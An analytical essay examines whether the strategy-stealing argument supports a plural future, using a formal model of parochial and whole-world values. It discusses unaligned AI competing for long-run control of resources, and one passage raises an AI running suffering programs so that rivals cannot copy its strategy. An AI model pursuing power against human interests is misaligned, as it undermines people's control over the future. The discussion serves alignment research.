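# Does share-preserving pluralism presuppose parochial values?

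## The strategy-stealing argument and the future it promises

According to the strategy-stealing argument, a group that starts with a certain fraction of the world's resources can keep roughly that fraction in the long run, whatever it values, because it can use any method a rival group uses to get ahead. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims of the people they work for), set out the argument in 2019. He wanted to know whether people could compete successfully with AI systems that had their own goals.

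If every group can keep the share it starts with, we can hope for a future that doesn't go to a single winner. Monks, utilitarians and people who mainly want to enjoy their free time could each go on living by their own values in their own part of the world, or eventually of the galaxy.

A faction is a group of agents, human or artificial, that shares a set of final values and controls resources. Its share is the fraction it controls of all resources, or of influence over the long-run future. A settlement is the set of rules, agreed or enforced, that determines which faction controls what and within which limits. A faction's domain is the region or resources that a settlement lets it use as it likes. Share-preserving pluralism is the hope that factions will keep their shares and that this will yield a fair future with many value systems. The question is whether this works only for factions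 with parochial values, a term used here without reproach for values that depend only on what happens in the holder's own domain.

### Ninety-nine groups against one

In Christiano's example, humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from theirs, controls the other 1%. Suppose the humans divide themselves into 99 groups with 1% each. If each group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, there is no reason to expect any of the hundred competitors to pull ahead, so the humans should together end up with about 99% of the influence.

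The example works only if the human groups can do as well as the AI, which is the strategy-stealing assumption. For any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size must have an analogous one that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to do with it. Flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they want in the very long run, whereas an AI with a simple fixed goal may know exactly. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible (the stock example of an arbitrary goal) can plan backwards from that goal, while the humans have to accumulate resources and keep their options open. The assumption is that this puts them at little disadvantage, because a good plan for achieving one particular thing in the distant future is mostly a plan for becoming powerful first.

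Strategies for making money are easy to copy. If the AI makes a fortune by trading, an equally capable AI that works for people can make the same trades, and the only difference is who gets the profits. Land and raw materials are much the same, since a mine yields the same ore whether its owner wants paperclips or cathedrals. Other kinds of strategy are harder to copy. Someone may get ahead by working mainly with people who share her values, and a rival can do the same only if the rival's values are at least as common. A parliament may have obscure procedures that happen to favour one set of values, and the other side cannot undo that without setting up a different parliament.

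The word "stealing" is misleading because the argument does not depend on watching an opponent play. It comes from the mathematics of two-player games, where the strategy-stealing argument shows that in certain symmetric games the second player cannot have a guaranteed win. If the second player had a winning method, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that method herself. In Christiano's version, the human side is supposed to use, from the start, whatever procedure the AI used to find its strategy. One reader of his post objected with a story about a gunfighter who plans to copy his opponent's strategy, but the strategy is to shoot first, so he is killed before he can copy it. Christiano's argument does not require humans to wait and copy in this way. The objection still has some force, though, because a first strike succeeds against people who do not know they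 have an enemy.

Christiano focuses on shares because he reasons that the long-term outcome depends on which outcomes are physically possible and how much weight different preferences carry in choosing among them. Present decisions hardly affect the range of possible outcomes, which depends on distant stars. They might bring forward the settlement of space by decades, but that is little compared with the millions of millennia that astronomical events take. Extinction aside, present decisions therefore affect the long-term outcome mainly by changing the weights.

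### Why symmetry protects a majority

Christiano relied on a proof by Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, for the step from equal abilities to equal shares. Her model has *n* players, each of whom chooses an action. Player *i* receives a share *s*ᵢ that depends on everybody's actions and on a fact about the environment, *X*, which the players may not know, such as where the ore lies. No share is negative and the shares add up to 1, which is why the game is called "unit-sum". The game is symmetric if the players' names make no difference, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who coordinate, and its policy is a probability distribution over its members' joint actions, so they can randomize together.

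Take twelve players, with three in a minority coalition and nine in a majority coalition. The majority proceeds like this:

1. It splits into three teams of three, each as large as the minority.
2. Every team adopts the minority's own policy and rolls its own dice, independently of the others.
3. There are now four teams of equal size with the same policy, in a game where names make no difference. All four therefore have the same expected share, whatever *X* turns out to be.
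4. Four equal expectations that add up to 1 must each be 1/4, so the minority can expect a quarter and the majority three quarters.

For any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*. If each percent of the world's resources counts as a player, Christiano's example is the case *k* = 100. The majority does not need to be better organised than its opponent, because its members only have to coordinate within teams of the opponent's size.

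The proof is short and establishes little. The majority must know the minority's policy to copy it, and Taylor points out that a good action in real life depends on the actor's position, so it is unclear what copying would mean. The proof also assumes that the total to be divided is fixed, which leaves out wars that destroy part of it. Finally, a coalition whose size falls between round fractions may get less than its proportional share. A commenter on the post noted that in some games a coalition of just under two thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

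Taylor's guarantee covers only majorities, a limit that matters more for pluralism than it did for Christiano's purpose. She describes a game in which everybody names a number from 1 to *k* and those who named the most popular number split the whole. A majority coalition can pick a number at random and have all its members name it. Outsiders guess that number once in *k* times, so with a thousand numbers the majority can expect at least 99.9% of everything. The game is symmetric, yet a faction with 20% of the players gets almost nothing if it is outside the coalition. Christiano accepts the same asymmetry when he says that a majority can steal strategies from a minority but not the other way around. This asymmetry helps humans with 99%, but in a future with many value systems nearly every faction is a minority, and symmetry alone does not stop the rest from combining against it.

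The guarantee also concerns expected shares, which can differ from the shares players end up with. Suppose each player chooses a place to dig, and whoever digs nearest to a hidden seam of gold takes all of it. If the players all choose their spots by the same random method, their expected shares are equal, but one of them still gets all the gold. A future decided this way would have a single owner.

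### An approximation with known failures

Christiano thinks the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it could fail, though he does not think it is really true. The failure he considers most important is AI that nobody knows how to align. The others he lists are values that drift from one generation to the next, institutions that pursue their own ends, human bodies that need protecting, human minds that others can manipulate, ideologies that spread more easily than their rivals, bargaining in which some values confer an advantage, recklessness, easier coordination among agents with simple goals, odd effects of simulated worlds, and the fact that people want many things besides influence over the distant future. Some readers who admired the post thought his list showed that the assumption is mostly false.

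The philosopher Joe Carlsmith restated the idea in *Can goodness compete?*, a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025. Suppose a utilitarian is competing with a paperclip maximiser. The utilitarian can copy everything the paperclip maximiser does, including when it fights and when it negotiates, until the end, when the maximiser builds paperclips and the utilitarian builds whatever contains the most happiness. If that is right, having good values doesn't put an agent at a competitive disadvantage.

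Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. The utilitarian cannot copy this strategy without destroying the resources she meant to use, and she cannot negotiate a truce, because the locust does not regard the burning as a waste. Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures would probably require limits on at least this kind of competitor. But the power needed to impose such limits frightens him too.

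### From keeping a share to a fair future

Suppose these difficulties turn out to be manageable, so that factions large and small really do keep what they start with. The hope for a fair and plural future still needs another step, which shows up once the reasoning is written out:

1. Several factions each start with some share.
2. For any strategy that one faction can use to gain influence, a faction of similar size has an analogous one.
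3. So each faction keeps roughly its starting share over the long run.
4. **A faction that keeps a given share gets a proportionate part of what it values.**
5. So the long-run future is fair and plural: many value systems survive in it, and each does as well as its share allows.

The fourth premise is the one under examination. Everything before it is about control. The quantity *s*ᵢ in Taylor's game is a share of something, and her model has no term for what the players want or how pleased they are with the result. The fourth premise turns shares into satisfaction, and a proof about shares cannot supply that. (One can also object to the word "fair" on the ground that the starting shares were unjust, which is a separate quarrel.)

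The premise is sensible for some factions. If a faction wants to run as many monasteries as possible on its own land, and twice the land means twice the monasteries, then a tenth of the world gives it a tenth of what it could have had with the whole. But a faction that wants no animal to suffer anywhere could keep its tenth, treat every animal there kindly, and still have almost nothing it wants, because the other nine tenths are full of slaughterhouses. Its values are whole-world values, meaning that they depend on what happens in every domain.

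These five lines seldom appear together in print, but several texts contain the fourth. The blog post *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* ties value directly to share. According to the post, if humanity accidentally hands half of its power to AI systems, the result is half as good as keeping everything, and if a paperclip maximiser gets 10% of the power and turns it into paperclips, only 10% of the value is lost. That arithmetic works for paperclips because they are merely useless to us, but it would fail if the AI spent its tenth on torture. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) states as an explicit assumption that a coalition's fraction of influence roughly matches the fraction of the greatest possible value that it can achieve. It leaves to moral philosophy the question of whether an outcome with 99% of that value is acceptable.

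Both of those texts consider only two parties, humans and AI. The essay *Stratified Utopia* (2025) comes much closer to pluralism. It distinguishes mundane values, such as raising children and enjoying the weekend, from exotic ones, such as maximising the total wellbeing in the universe. In the future it describes, people with mundane values would get the Earth and its surroundings, and people with exotic values would get the distant galaxies. The essay argues, among other things, that this split is fair even if 99% of the cosmos goes to the exotic side, because each side then gets about 99% of what it wants. It gives this future a probability of only about 5%, the product of rough guesses for four conditions (75%, 50%, 45% and 30%).

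A footnote to the essay contains a small model that shows where the premise enters. Let *x* be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to the exotic side and *y* the fraction of distant resources that does. Then

- the mundane side's utility is 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*);
- the exotic side's utility is *x* + 100*y*.

If the two sides split everything equally, each scores 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each scores 100 out of a possible 101, far more than under the equal split. But each side's formula counts only the resources that side holds. The mundane side would score 100 whether the exotic side filled the distant galaxies with music or with misery. Because the model assumes parochial values, we cannot use it to judge whether the bargain would please people who also care how the other side uses its resources.

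A critic raised this in the comments on *Stratified Utopia*, observing that one person may regard wild nature as full of suffering, while another may regard a world entirely managed by AI as torture for everyone in it. The critic argued that each person's utopia makes the world worse in the other's view, and that dividing up the universe does not help. The author replied that compatibility is a claim about the values people actually hold, and that the people most troubled by suffering in nature tend to care about the whole cosmos, so distant galaxies would matter to them far more than the Earth does. The author admitted having no good answer for someone who wishes only that there be no suffering on Earth, but added that such values seem rare. That may be so, but the reply rests on an impression, and the critic asked for evidence.

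*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, draws a similar inference with more conditions. Most of society might turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while a smaller utilitarian group takes all the other galaxies within reach, and both would then have a future close to the best they could imagine. Forethought expects this to come about through trade and does not rely on strategy-stealing. It considers large gains from trade unlikely between views that hold that value rises in proportion to resources without limit and that no part of the future counts for less than another, since each side would then want all the galaxies. It also warns that threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the value that trade had created.

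An audience member at Carlsmith's talk made the more sweeping proposal of allowing every value system except the locusts. Carlsmith granted that one could take this view, which he summed up as "No locusts, no sadists, everyone else, fine", but said one would still have to work through the other ways strategy-stealing can fail. His summary also excludes sadists, who, as he remarked, need not be especially good at competing. The reason for excluding them must therefore be what they would do with their own shares, rather than a risk that they would take over other people's.

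Christiano belongs on either list of believers only with qualification. His earlier essay *Why might the future be good?* (Christiano 2013) already contained part of the idea: anyone who cares about the future, whether they hope to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves, has reason to hold on to a reasonable share of its resources. But the essay's optimism rests on his expectation that people's long-term values would turn out broadly similar once they had thought them over. A future shaped by a mixture of those values would then be only modestly worse, by his own lights, than one shaped by his values alone. He guessed at a factor of 10 and thought a factor of 1,000 unlikely. If people mostly agree about what is good, they don't need separate domains.

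By 2019 Christiano was addressing the difficulty directly. His example ends with resources going to things that humans like, but he did not claim that each human faction would therefore get its fair share. In the comments on the post, a reader asked him to separate the narrow assumption, that people can capture a similar amount of flexible influence, from a stronger one, that the world and our values are such that this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. The stronger assumption closely resembles the fourth premise. In the post itself, under the heading of bargaining, Christiano wrote that if powerful agents decide together what to do with the universe, they probably will not each control a slice and make their own decisions about it. One reason he gave was that agents may have "meddling preferences", which he explained as caring what you do with your part of the universe. He had no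 strong view about how severe the resulting problem was, but could imagine it being a big deal.

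## Values about one's own domain and values about the whole

Some notation makes it easier to examine Christiano's worry about agents who care what you do with your part of the universe. Suppose a settlement divides the world among *n* factions, and let *x*ᵢ stand for everything that happens in faction *i*'s domain. The whole outcome is the list *x* = (*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ). Let the number *V*ᵢ(*x*) measure how good that outcome is by faction *i*'s values.

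In this notation, faction *i* has parochial values if *V*ᵢ depends only on *x*ᵢ, and whole-world values if *V*ᵢ depends on all the entries. Many values lie in between. For example, a scattered people might care about its own domain and two others where relatives live, and be indifferent to the rest.

These definitions concern what a faction wants as an end in itself. A parochial faction may still watch its neighbour's army, because the army could cross the border and change *x*ᵢ. It may also complain about a neighbour's factory, since smoke that drifts over the border is part of what happens in the faction's own domain.

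### Sums, averages and "nowhere at all"

The simplest whole-world values are additive. The faction applies one measure of goodness, *u*, to each domain and adds up the results:

*V*ᵢ(*x*) = *u*(*x*₁) + *u*(*x*₂) + … + *u*(*x*ₙ)

If *u* counts happy lives, adding a thousand of them improves the world by the same amount wherever they are and whatever happens elsewhere. *No easy eutopia* (2025), the companion essay to *Convergence and Compromise*, describes these as views on which each parcel of resources contributes independently to the value of the world.

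Other whole-world values are non-additive. The standard example is average utilitarianism, which measures a world by the average welfare of everyone in it. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, contrast it with total utilitarianism, which adds welfare up. (An axiology is a theory of how good different possible worlds are.) They ask whether people unaffected by a choice can change which option is better. Such people can on the average view but not on the total view, so a total utilitarian may ignore them when choosing between two options.

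Suppose a faction has ten people in its domain, all at welfare 8, and could add ten more at welfare 5. If the other domains contain ninety people at welfare 8, adding the newcomers lowers the world's average from 8 to about 7.7. If those ninety people are at welfare 4 instead, it raises the average from 4.4 to about 4.45. So a faction that cares about the world's average can't decide whether to add people to its own domain without knowing the welfare of people in the others.

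This distinction matters less in a very large world. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the unaffected population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with an additive view that scores each life by how far its welfare exceeds that population's average. A small faction that cares about average welfare can therefore evaluate its own decisions additively if it knows that average.

Many other values are non-additive. A conservationist may want at least one domain to keep its old forests but see no added value in a second domain doing so. A proud faction may want to come first in some ranking. An abolitionist may want no slaves anywhere, and consider a world with one slave as complete a failure as a world with a million.

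A result in economics suggests that it is hard to tell which kind of values a faction has by watching how it runs its own domain. In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011) studied markets in which people care about what others have as well as about their own consumption. They focused on people whose ranking of their own bundles of goods stays the same whatever anyone else has. Such a person may be miserable because her neighbour is starving, but the neighbour's hunger doesn't affect whether she would rather buy bread or rice. Under some technical assumptions, they proved that these people, and only these, buy exactly what they would buy if they cared only about their own consumption. The market therefore settles on the same prices and allocation in both cases. If people care only about themselves, no other allocation could make anyone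 better off without making someone else worse off, but if they also care about one another, there may be another allocation that they would all prefer.

Two factions might likewise farm their domains in the same way and trade on the same terms, even if one is indifferent to the world outside and the other grieves over it. Such conduct is therefore weak evidence of parochial values. It would be stronger evidence if the faction could spend money on its neighbours, for example by paying for missionaries, and chose not to. But in the economists' model, people buy goods only for their own use.

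### Rankings that reach across borders

Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (January 2024) gives a fuller account of the meddling preferences that Christiano mentioned. Carlsmith imagines dividing the world into spaces that properly belong to different people, such as their houses, gardens and bodies. Some of our preferences are about whether the boundaries work as they should, so that nobody steals and all deals are voluntary. Meddling preferences are about what other people do inside their own space. (The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "external preferences" are closely related.) Carlsmith's imaginary neighbourhood includes a stamp collector, a Mormon, a man who drinks in front of bad television, and a law-abiding sect whose members fill their garages with paperclips. If someone objects to any of them, the traditional liberal answer is that it's none of his business, as long as they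 aren't hurting anybody.

That answer is hard to reconcile with having an axiology, a view about how good the whole world is. Such a view covers every region of the world, which is why Carlsmith remarks that axiology "is no respecter of boundaries". Anyone who ranks whole worlds has to compare worlds that differ only in what you do in your garden. Unless they rank all those worlds equally, they prefer some of the things you might do there to others.

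If the ranking is also impartial, it must depend on what happens in other domains, unless the faction is indifferent to everything. Suppose there are two domains and a faction thinks it makes no difference which of them a thing happens in, so that *V*(*a*, *b*) = *V*(*b*, *a*) for any contents *a* and *b*. If the faction cares only about the first domain, the value of (*a*, *b*) depends on *a* alone and the value of (*b*, *a*) on *b* alone. Since the two values are equal, *a* and *b* must be equally good. But *a* and *b* could be anything, so the faction doesn't care about anything. Parochial values must therefore single out a particular domain as "here" or "ours", and people who think that pain is bad wherever it occurs already have whole-world values.

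Carlsmith allows for one exception, though he thinks it is rare. A person could judge worlds only by how much the people in them respect one another's boundaries, and have no preferences about what they do within those boundaries. By the definitions above, this person has whole-world values, because a theft in any domain would count against the outcome, but she has no wish to meddle.

To call a preference meddling, we also need to know what properly belongs to whom. In his 1950 article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the economist Kenneth Arrow let each individual rank complete descriptions of society by any standard. He used "tastes" for the ranking that reflects a person's own consumption, and "values" for the ranking that also takes in her standards of fairness or her wish to outdo others. He said the line between them is blurred, since someone who enjoys the sight of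 a neighbour's well-kept lawn feels much the same pleasure that she takes in her own. Arrow did not dispute the intuition that preferences about what is none of one's business shouldn't count, but he insisted that deciding which preferences those are is itself a value judgement. He could see no formal difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke on his grounds and his extreme distaste for heathenism in Central Africa.

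Once there are domains, we can distinguish the smoke from the distant heathens, because only the smoke changes *x*ᵢ. But this depends on the borders the settlement has already drawn. Arrow's point then applies to how they were drawn, since somebody had to decide that the air over a man's land belongs to his domain and the souls of strangers do not.

Having a meddling preference also doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. Carlsmith thinks other people could be making better use of their private resources all the time, but he still thinks it would be wrong to take over their gardens as soon as he had the power to get away with it.

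### Neither selfish nor easily satisfied

Parochial values are not necessarily selfish. A commune whose members would die for one another but never think about outsiders has parochial values, even though every member is an altruist. Arrow gives the example of a member of Thorstein Veblen's leisure class who judges a society only by how his income compares with other people's. This man is thoroughly selfish, but his values are not parochial, because his satisfaction depends on what everyone else earns.

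One person can also hold values of both kinds. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of himself or with something that everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. He values simulations of himself a thousand times as much as the shared good, and other people's simulations of themselves hardly at all. If *s*ᵢ is the amount of resources that person *i* spends on his own simulations and *c*ⱼ the amount that person *j* spends on the shared good, then

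*V*ᵢ(*x*) = 1000*s*ᵢ + (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

Parochial values concern one's own domain, while values about the whole concern every domain. Forethought expects real values to fall along a spectrum from valuing copies of oneself, through valuing societies that share one's nationality or culture, to valuing whatever is objectively valuable, if anything is.

How parochial a value is depends partly on where the borders are drawn. A nationalist has parochial values if the settlement puts his whole nation in one domain, but not if it splits the nation across twelve. *No easy eutopia* discusses views on which it matters what humanity does inside its own "bubble", however many other civilisations the universe may contain. Someone who holds such a view is parochial towards aliens, but may still care a great deal about what other human factions do.

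Parochial values can be hard to satisfy, too. *No easy eutopia* calls a view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as close to the best feasible one, and "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range. A sect that wants a thousand acres and some quiet is parochial and easygoing. A sect that wants as many statues of its founder as its domain can hold is also parochial, since it doesn't object to what others do with their domains, but it is fussy because it will always want more land. A conservationist who wants one old forest to survive somewhere has whole-world values and is easygoing.

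### Worthless uses and bad uses

Factions with whole-world values can have very different complaints about their neighbours. The paperclip maximiser that Bostrom (2003) described in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It would want your domain, but its only complaint about what you do there would be that you aren't making paperclips, whether you run hospitals or torture chambers.

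We can make this exact by comparing a neighbour's domain with dead rock. Hold everything else fixed, and replace *x*ⱼ with a domain that contains nothing but lifeless matter. Then, for faction *i*,

- the neighbour's use is good if *V*ᵢ is higher with *x*ⱼ than with the dead rock;
- it is worthless if *V*ᵢ is the same either way;
- it is bad if *V*ᵢ is lower with *x*ⱼ than with the dead rock.

The comparison has to be with dead rock rather than untouched nature, because someone who thinks most wild animals suffer will regard a wilderness as bad.

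A faction can be disappointed by a use of your domain that it considers merely worthless. The maximiser would rather see paperclips on your land, but the most it can lose there is the paperclips that might have been made, and it would give up nothing just to have your cathedrals demolished. A faction that considers your use bad would give up some of its own resources to have them demolished. It is worse off than if nobody had ever settled your domain, and it may keep losing as you prosper, even if you never touch anything it owns. It also has reason to fear a neighbour who makes threats. Much of the trouble that whole-world values cause for a division into domains comes from uses that some faction considers bad.

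Forethought sorts other people's projects in much the same way. In its examples, a coalition that punishes wrongdoers excessively produces negative value, one that leaves large stretches of space as nature reserves produces no value, and ordinary personal consumption has weakly positive value. Someone who worries about wild animals would count the reserves as negative.

Carlsmith distinguishes values that are "actively evil" from those that are "merely meaningless", and thinks the difference affects when we may interfere. He imagines the podcaster Lex Fridman waking up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclip-makers, where there is no suffering and very little happiness. It seems to him that Fridman should mostly leave them alone, however much he prefers fun to paperclips. Carlsmith also notes that when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, wants people to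 feel tempted to take over an alien world, he gives the aliens wars or an equivalent of factory farming. In one of his stories they eat their own conscious children, and not many readers would have felt the same temptation if the aliens had merely wasted their planets.

Carlsmith considers a future in which the paperclip sect lawfully acquires most of the universe, while everyone else keeps a secure and very ample back garden. He would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their property.

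Under non-additive values, a use can be bad even if nothing in it would be bad on its own. Forethought mentions egalitarian views on which making well-off people even better off can be bad because it increases inequality. On such a view, a rich and happy neighbour can make the world worse just by becoming richer and happier.

### Six holders

The definitions can be tried out on six holders of values, with the first domain belonging to the holder in each case.

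| Holder | What *V*₁ measures | Kind of value | What the holder thinks of other factions' uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monastery that wants to be left alone | Life in the monastery | Parochial | Indifferent to all of them |
| A paperclip maximiser | Paperclips in all domains | Whole-world, additive | Good if they include paperclips, otherwise worthless |
| A classical utilitarian | Happiness minus suffering in all domains | Whole-world, additive | Good, worthless or bad, depending on the balance |
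| Someone who wants no suffering anywhere | Whether, or how much, anyone suffers | Whole-world, additive or not | Bad if anyone suffers, otherwise worthless |
| A faith that holds all people must worship rightly | Whether people everywhere worship rightly | Whole-world, additive or not | Depends on the theology |
| Someone who wants the largest domain | Size of own domain compared with the largest rival | Whole-world, a ranking | Indifferent to use, but not to size |

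The monks' wish to be left alone involves other people, but it concerns only what those people do to the monastery. Raids, noise and tourists at the gate are part of *x*₁. If the monks also care whether the whole world is saved, their values are no longer parochial.

If *p* counts paperclips, a paperclip maximiser with whole-world values has *V*₁ = *p*(*x*₁) + *p*(*x*₂) + … + *p*(*x*ₙ). When nobody else makes paperclips, every term after the first is zero and the sum equals *p*(*x*₁). A faction with whole-world values can therefore look exactly like a parochial one, as long as its neighbours produce neither what it wants nor what it hates. This may be why paperclips are such a comfortable example in discussions of strategy-stealing. Bostrom's wording, in which the machine's goal is to "manufacture" paperclips, also allows a second reading, in which it wants to make them itself and places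 no value on anyone else's. Its values would then be parochial, but it would be just as eager to acquire its neighbours' land.

A classical utilitarian will find uses of all three sorts in other people's domains. Carlsmith jokes about how little patience a strict utilitarian should have with hobbies, since the man with the bad television would get more pleasure from Mozart. By the dead-rock test, though, his evenings are good as long as he enjoys them on balance. The utilitarian objects only that they could be better, a much milder objection than the one she has to misery.

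Someone who wants **no suffering anywhere** could mean two things. On the all-or-nothing reading, *V*₁ is 1 if nobody suffers in any domain and 0 otherwise. If even one creature is suffering somewhere out of reach, nothing this faction does in its own domain can change *V*₁, and two torture chambers are no worse than one. Few people who say they want no suffering anywhere can mean quite that. More plausibly, they want as little suffering as possible, so *V*₁ is minus the total amount of suffering, and any reduction raises it.

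*No easy eutopia* describes a view that falls between these readings. It scores good things and bad things separately, and limits how much the good can count for. Suppose one flourishing star system is enough to get more than halfway to that limit, and bad things work the same way. In a civilisation of 10²² stars, a single star system's worth of bad things would then remove more than half of the value the civilisation could achieve.

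The faith requires right worship of everyone, so an unbeliever in any domain matters to it. Its values would be parochial if it required right worship only of its own members and they all lived in its domain. How an unbeliever matters depends on the faith's theology. If his failure to worship is a missed opportunity, his way of life is worthless to the faithful. If false worship offends God, his way of life is bad, and dead rock would be better. Two faiths that hold the second view can disagree more with each other than with people who have no religious concerns. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different deities, and no act of worship can serve both. Each would probably find it easier to bargain with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

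Suppose someone cares only about having the largest domain. She doesn't care what her neighbours do with their domains, so she has no meddling preferences in Carlsmith's sense, and telling her to mind her own business doesn't answer her. But she does care how large their domains are. If each *x*ⱼ records the size of a domain as well as its contents, her values depend on the whole list. When a rival settles empty territory that she never owned or wanted to use, her own domain doesn't change, but it may no longer be the largest. Ties aside, at most one faction with this ambition can succeed, however large the universe is.

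## When keeping a share keeps what a faction values

The hope for a fair and plural future relies on the premise that a faction that keeps a given share gets a proportionate part of what it values. A small model shows when that is true. The model and the figures and thresholds derived from it below are original illustrations, not results from the literature.

Let the world's resources add up to 1, and let a faction hold a share *s* of them. The faction values each unit in its own domain at +1 and each unit in anyone else's domain at −*k*, where *k* is zero or more. Dead rock counts as zero. To this faction, the whole outcome is worth

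*V* = *s* − *k*(1 − *s*)

The number *k* is a rate of exchange within the faction's own values, so we don't have to compare one faction's feelings with another's. If *k* is 5, the faction would give up to five units of its own resources to turn one unit of its neighbours' back into dead rock. *k* is also an average over everything the neighbours do. A *k* of 0.5 could mean that all their activities are mildly bad, or that they devote 1% of their resources to something fifty times as bad as the faction's own use is good and the rest to things it considers worthless.

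Suppose the faction has 90% of the world. If *k* is 0, its total is 0.9, as the premise implies. If *k* is 5, the total is 0.4. If *k* is 9, the total is zero, so by the faction's own values the world is no better than a lifeless universe, even though the faction owns 90% of it.

Forethought gives several reasons why bad things might outweigh good ones, which make a *k* of 9 more plausible than it may sound. Some moral views give more weight to the bad. Others score good and bad separately and put a meaningful limit only on the good. It may also take far fewer resources to make something terrible than to make anything good enough to compensate for it. Forethought is discussing resources used to carry out threats, but the same reasons apply to a neighbour who does terrible things because he enjoys them.

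### A larger share is still worth having

The formula can be rewritten as *V* = (1 + *k*)*s* − *k*, so each unit that passes from the neighbours to the faction adds 1 + *k* to its total. If *k* is 5, going from 90% to 91% raises the total by 0.06, from 0.40 to 0.46, which is six times what a parochial faction would gain. A faction that hates what its neighbours do therefore has more reason than most to want a larger share, and it can use the same methods as anyone else to get it. Carlsmith's contest between the utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser does not depend on how either feels about the other's spending.

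Taylor's proof also still applies. It concerns expected shares, and because *V* rises linearly with *s*, the faction maximises its expected value by maximising its expected share, whatever *k* is. Strategy-stealing therefore still works, at least while the total is fixed, but the faction can keep its share and still get a bad outcome. Dufwenberg and colleagues found a similar split between behaviour and satisfaction in their markets.

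The formula leaves out that copying a strategy can mean doing things a faction objects to. Carlsmith points out that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which only some competitors mind. In the comments on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might run programs that suffer, either because they are efficient or to stop anyone with scruples from copying it. Christiano replied that he was unsure whether the deliberate version was possible.

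Suppose such a method would raise a faction's share by 0.02 but do harm that the faction values at −0.05. If *k* is 0, the extra share is worth 0.02, which is less than the harm, so the faction should refuse. If *k* is 5, the extra share is worth 0.12 and outweighs the harm. On this arithmetic, the more a faction hates its neighbours' conduct, the stronger its reason to use methods it also hates. Only a rule against such methods, rather than a calculation of their results, would reliably stop it.

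The model also treats all the neighbours alike. With three or more factions, it can matter which of them loses units and which gains them. Suppose a faction values each unit held by one neighbour at −2 and each unit held by another at +0.5. Moving a single unit from the first to the second is worth 2.5 to it, so it might give up two units of its own to bring that about, even though it would still prefer a larger share, other things being equal.

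### Where to put the zero

A defender of the premise could reply that the bad results depend on where we put the zero. Suppose we score the faction at 0 when it holds nothing and at 1 when it holds everything. Its score is then (*V* + *k*)/(1 + *k*), which equals *s* for every *k*. On this scale, a faction with 90% of the world gets 90% of what it wants.

The algebra is correct, but a high score on this scale can mean very little. If *k* is 20, a faction with 90% of the world would prefer a lifeless universe to its own (*V* is −1.1), yet it still scores 90%. The scale measures how much better the faction's outcome is than the division it likes least, in which other people own everything, and that division may be dreadful. People who hope for a plural future presumably want each group to find the result worth having. Comparing the result with a lifeless universe is more informative for that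 purpose.

### Small factions reach zero first

The total falls below zero once *k* exceeds *s*/(1 − *s*). This threshold is 9 for a faction with 90% of the world, 1 for a faction with half, and about 0.11 for a faction with 10%. The table gives the total for each of these shares.

| Value placed on each unit of others' resources | Total with 90% | Total with 50% | Total with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
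| +0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| −0.1 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| −5 | 0.40 | −2.00 | −4.40 |
| −9 | 0 | −4.00 | −8.00 |

A faction's moderate dislike of its neighbours matters little if the faction is dominant, but a lot if it is small, because the neighbours then own most of the world. This is awkward for pluralism in particular, since shares get smaller as the number of factions grows. In a world of a hundred equal factions, each has a threshold of 1/99, so a faction that considers the average use of other people's resources even a fiftieth as bad as its own use is good would, by its own values, prefer that nothing existed.

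This can be true of every faction at once. Suppose two factions divide the world equally and each has a *k* of 2. Each keeps its full half but has a total of −0.5, so both would have preferred dead rock to this division.

A faction can prefer an empty world without being committed to acting on that preference, and the same is true of a meddling preference. Its members may also be mistaken about their own *k*. People are quicker to say that a world containing some practice would not be worth living in than to act as if they believed it.

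The average can also improve if a faction places some value on how most others use their shares. Suppose a faction holds 10% of the world and values its own use at +1 per unit, while a cruel neighbour holds 1%, whose use the faction values at −20 per unit. If the other 89% is worthless to the faction, its total is −0.1. If it values that 89% at +0.2 per unit, the total rises to about +0.08.

### Neighbours whose projects are welcome

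Now suppose the faction values other people's uses at +*c* per unit. Its total is *s* + *c*(1 − *s*), which is more than *s*. If *c* is 0.5, a faction with 10% of the world gets 0.55, more than five times its proportionate share. The premise is wrong here too, but nobody is likely to object, because the faction gets more than the premise implies.

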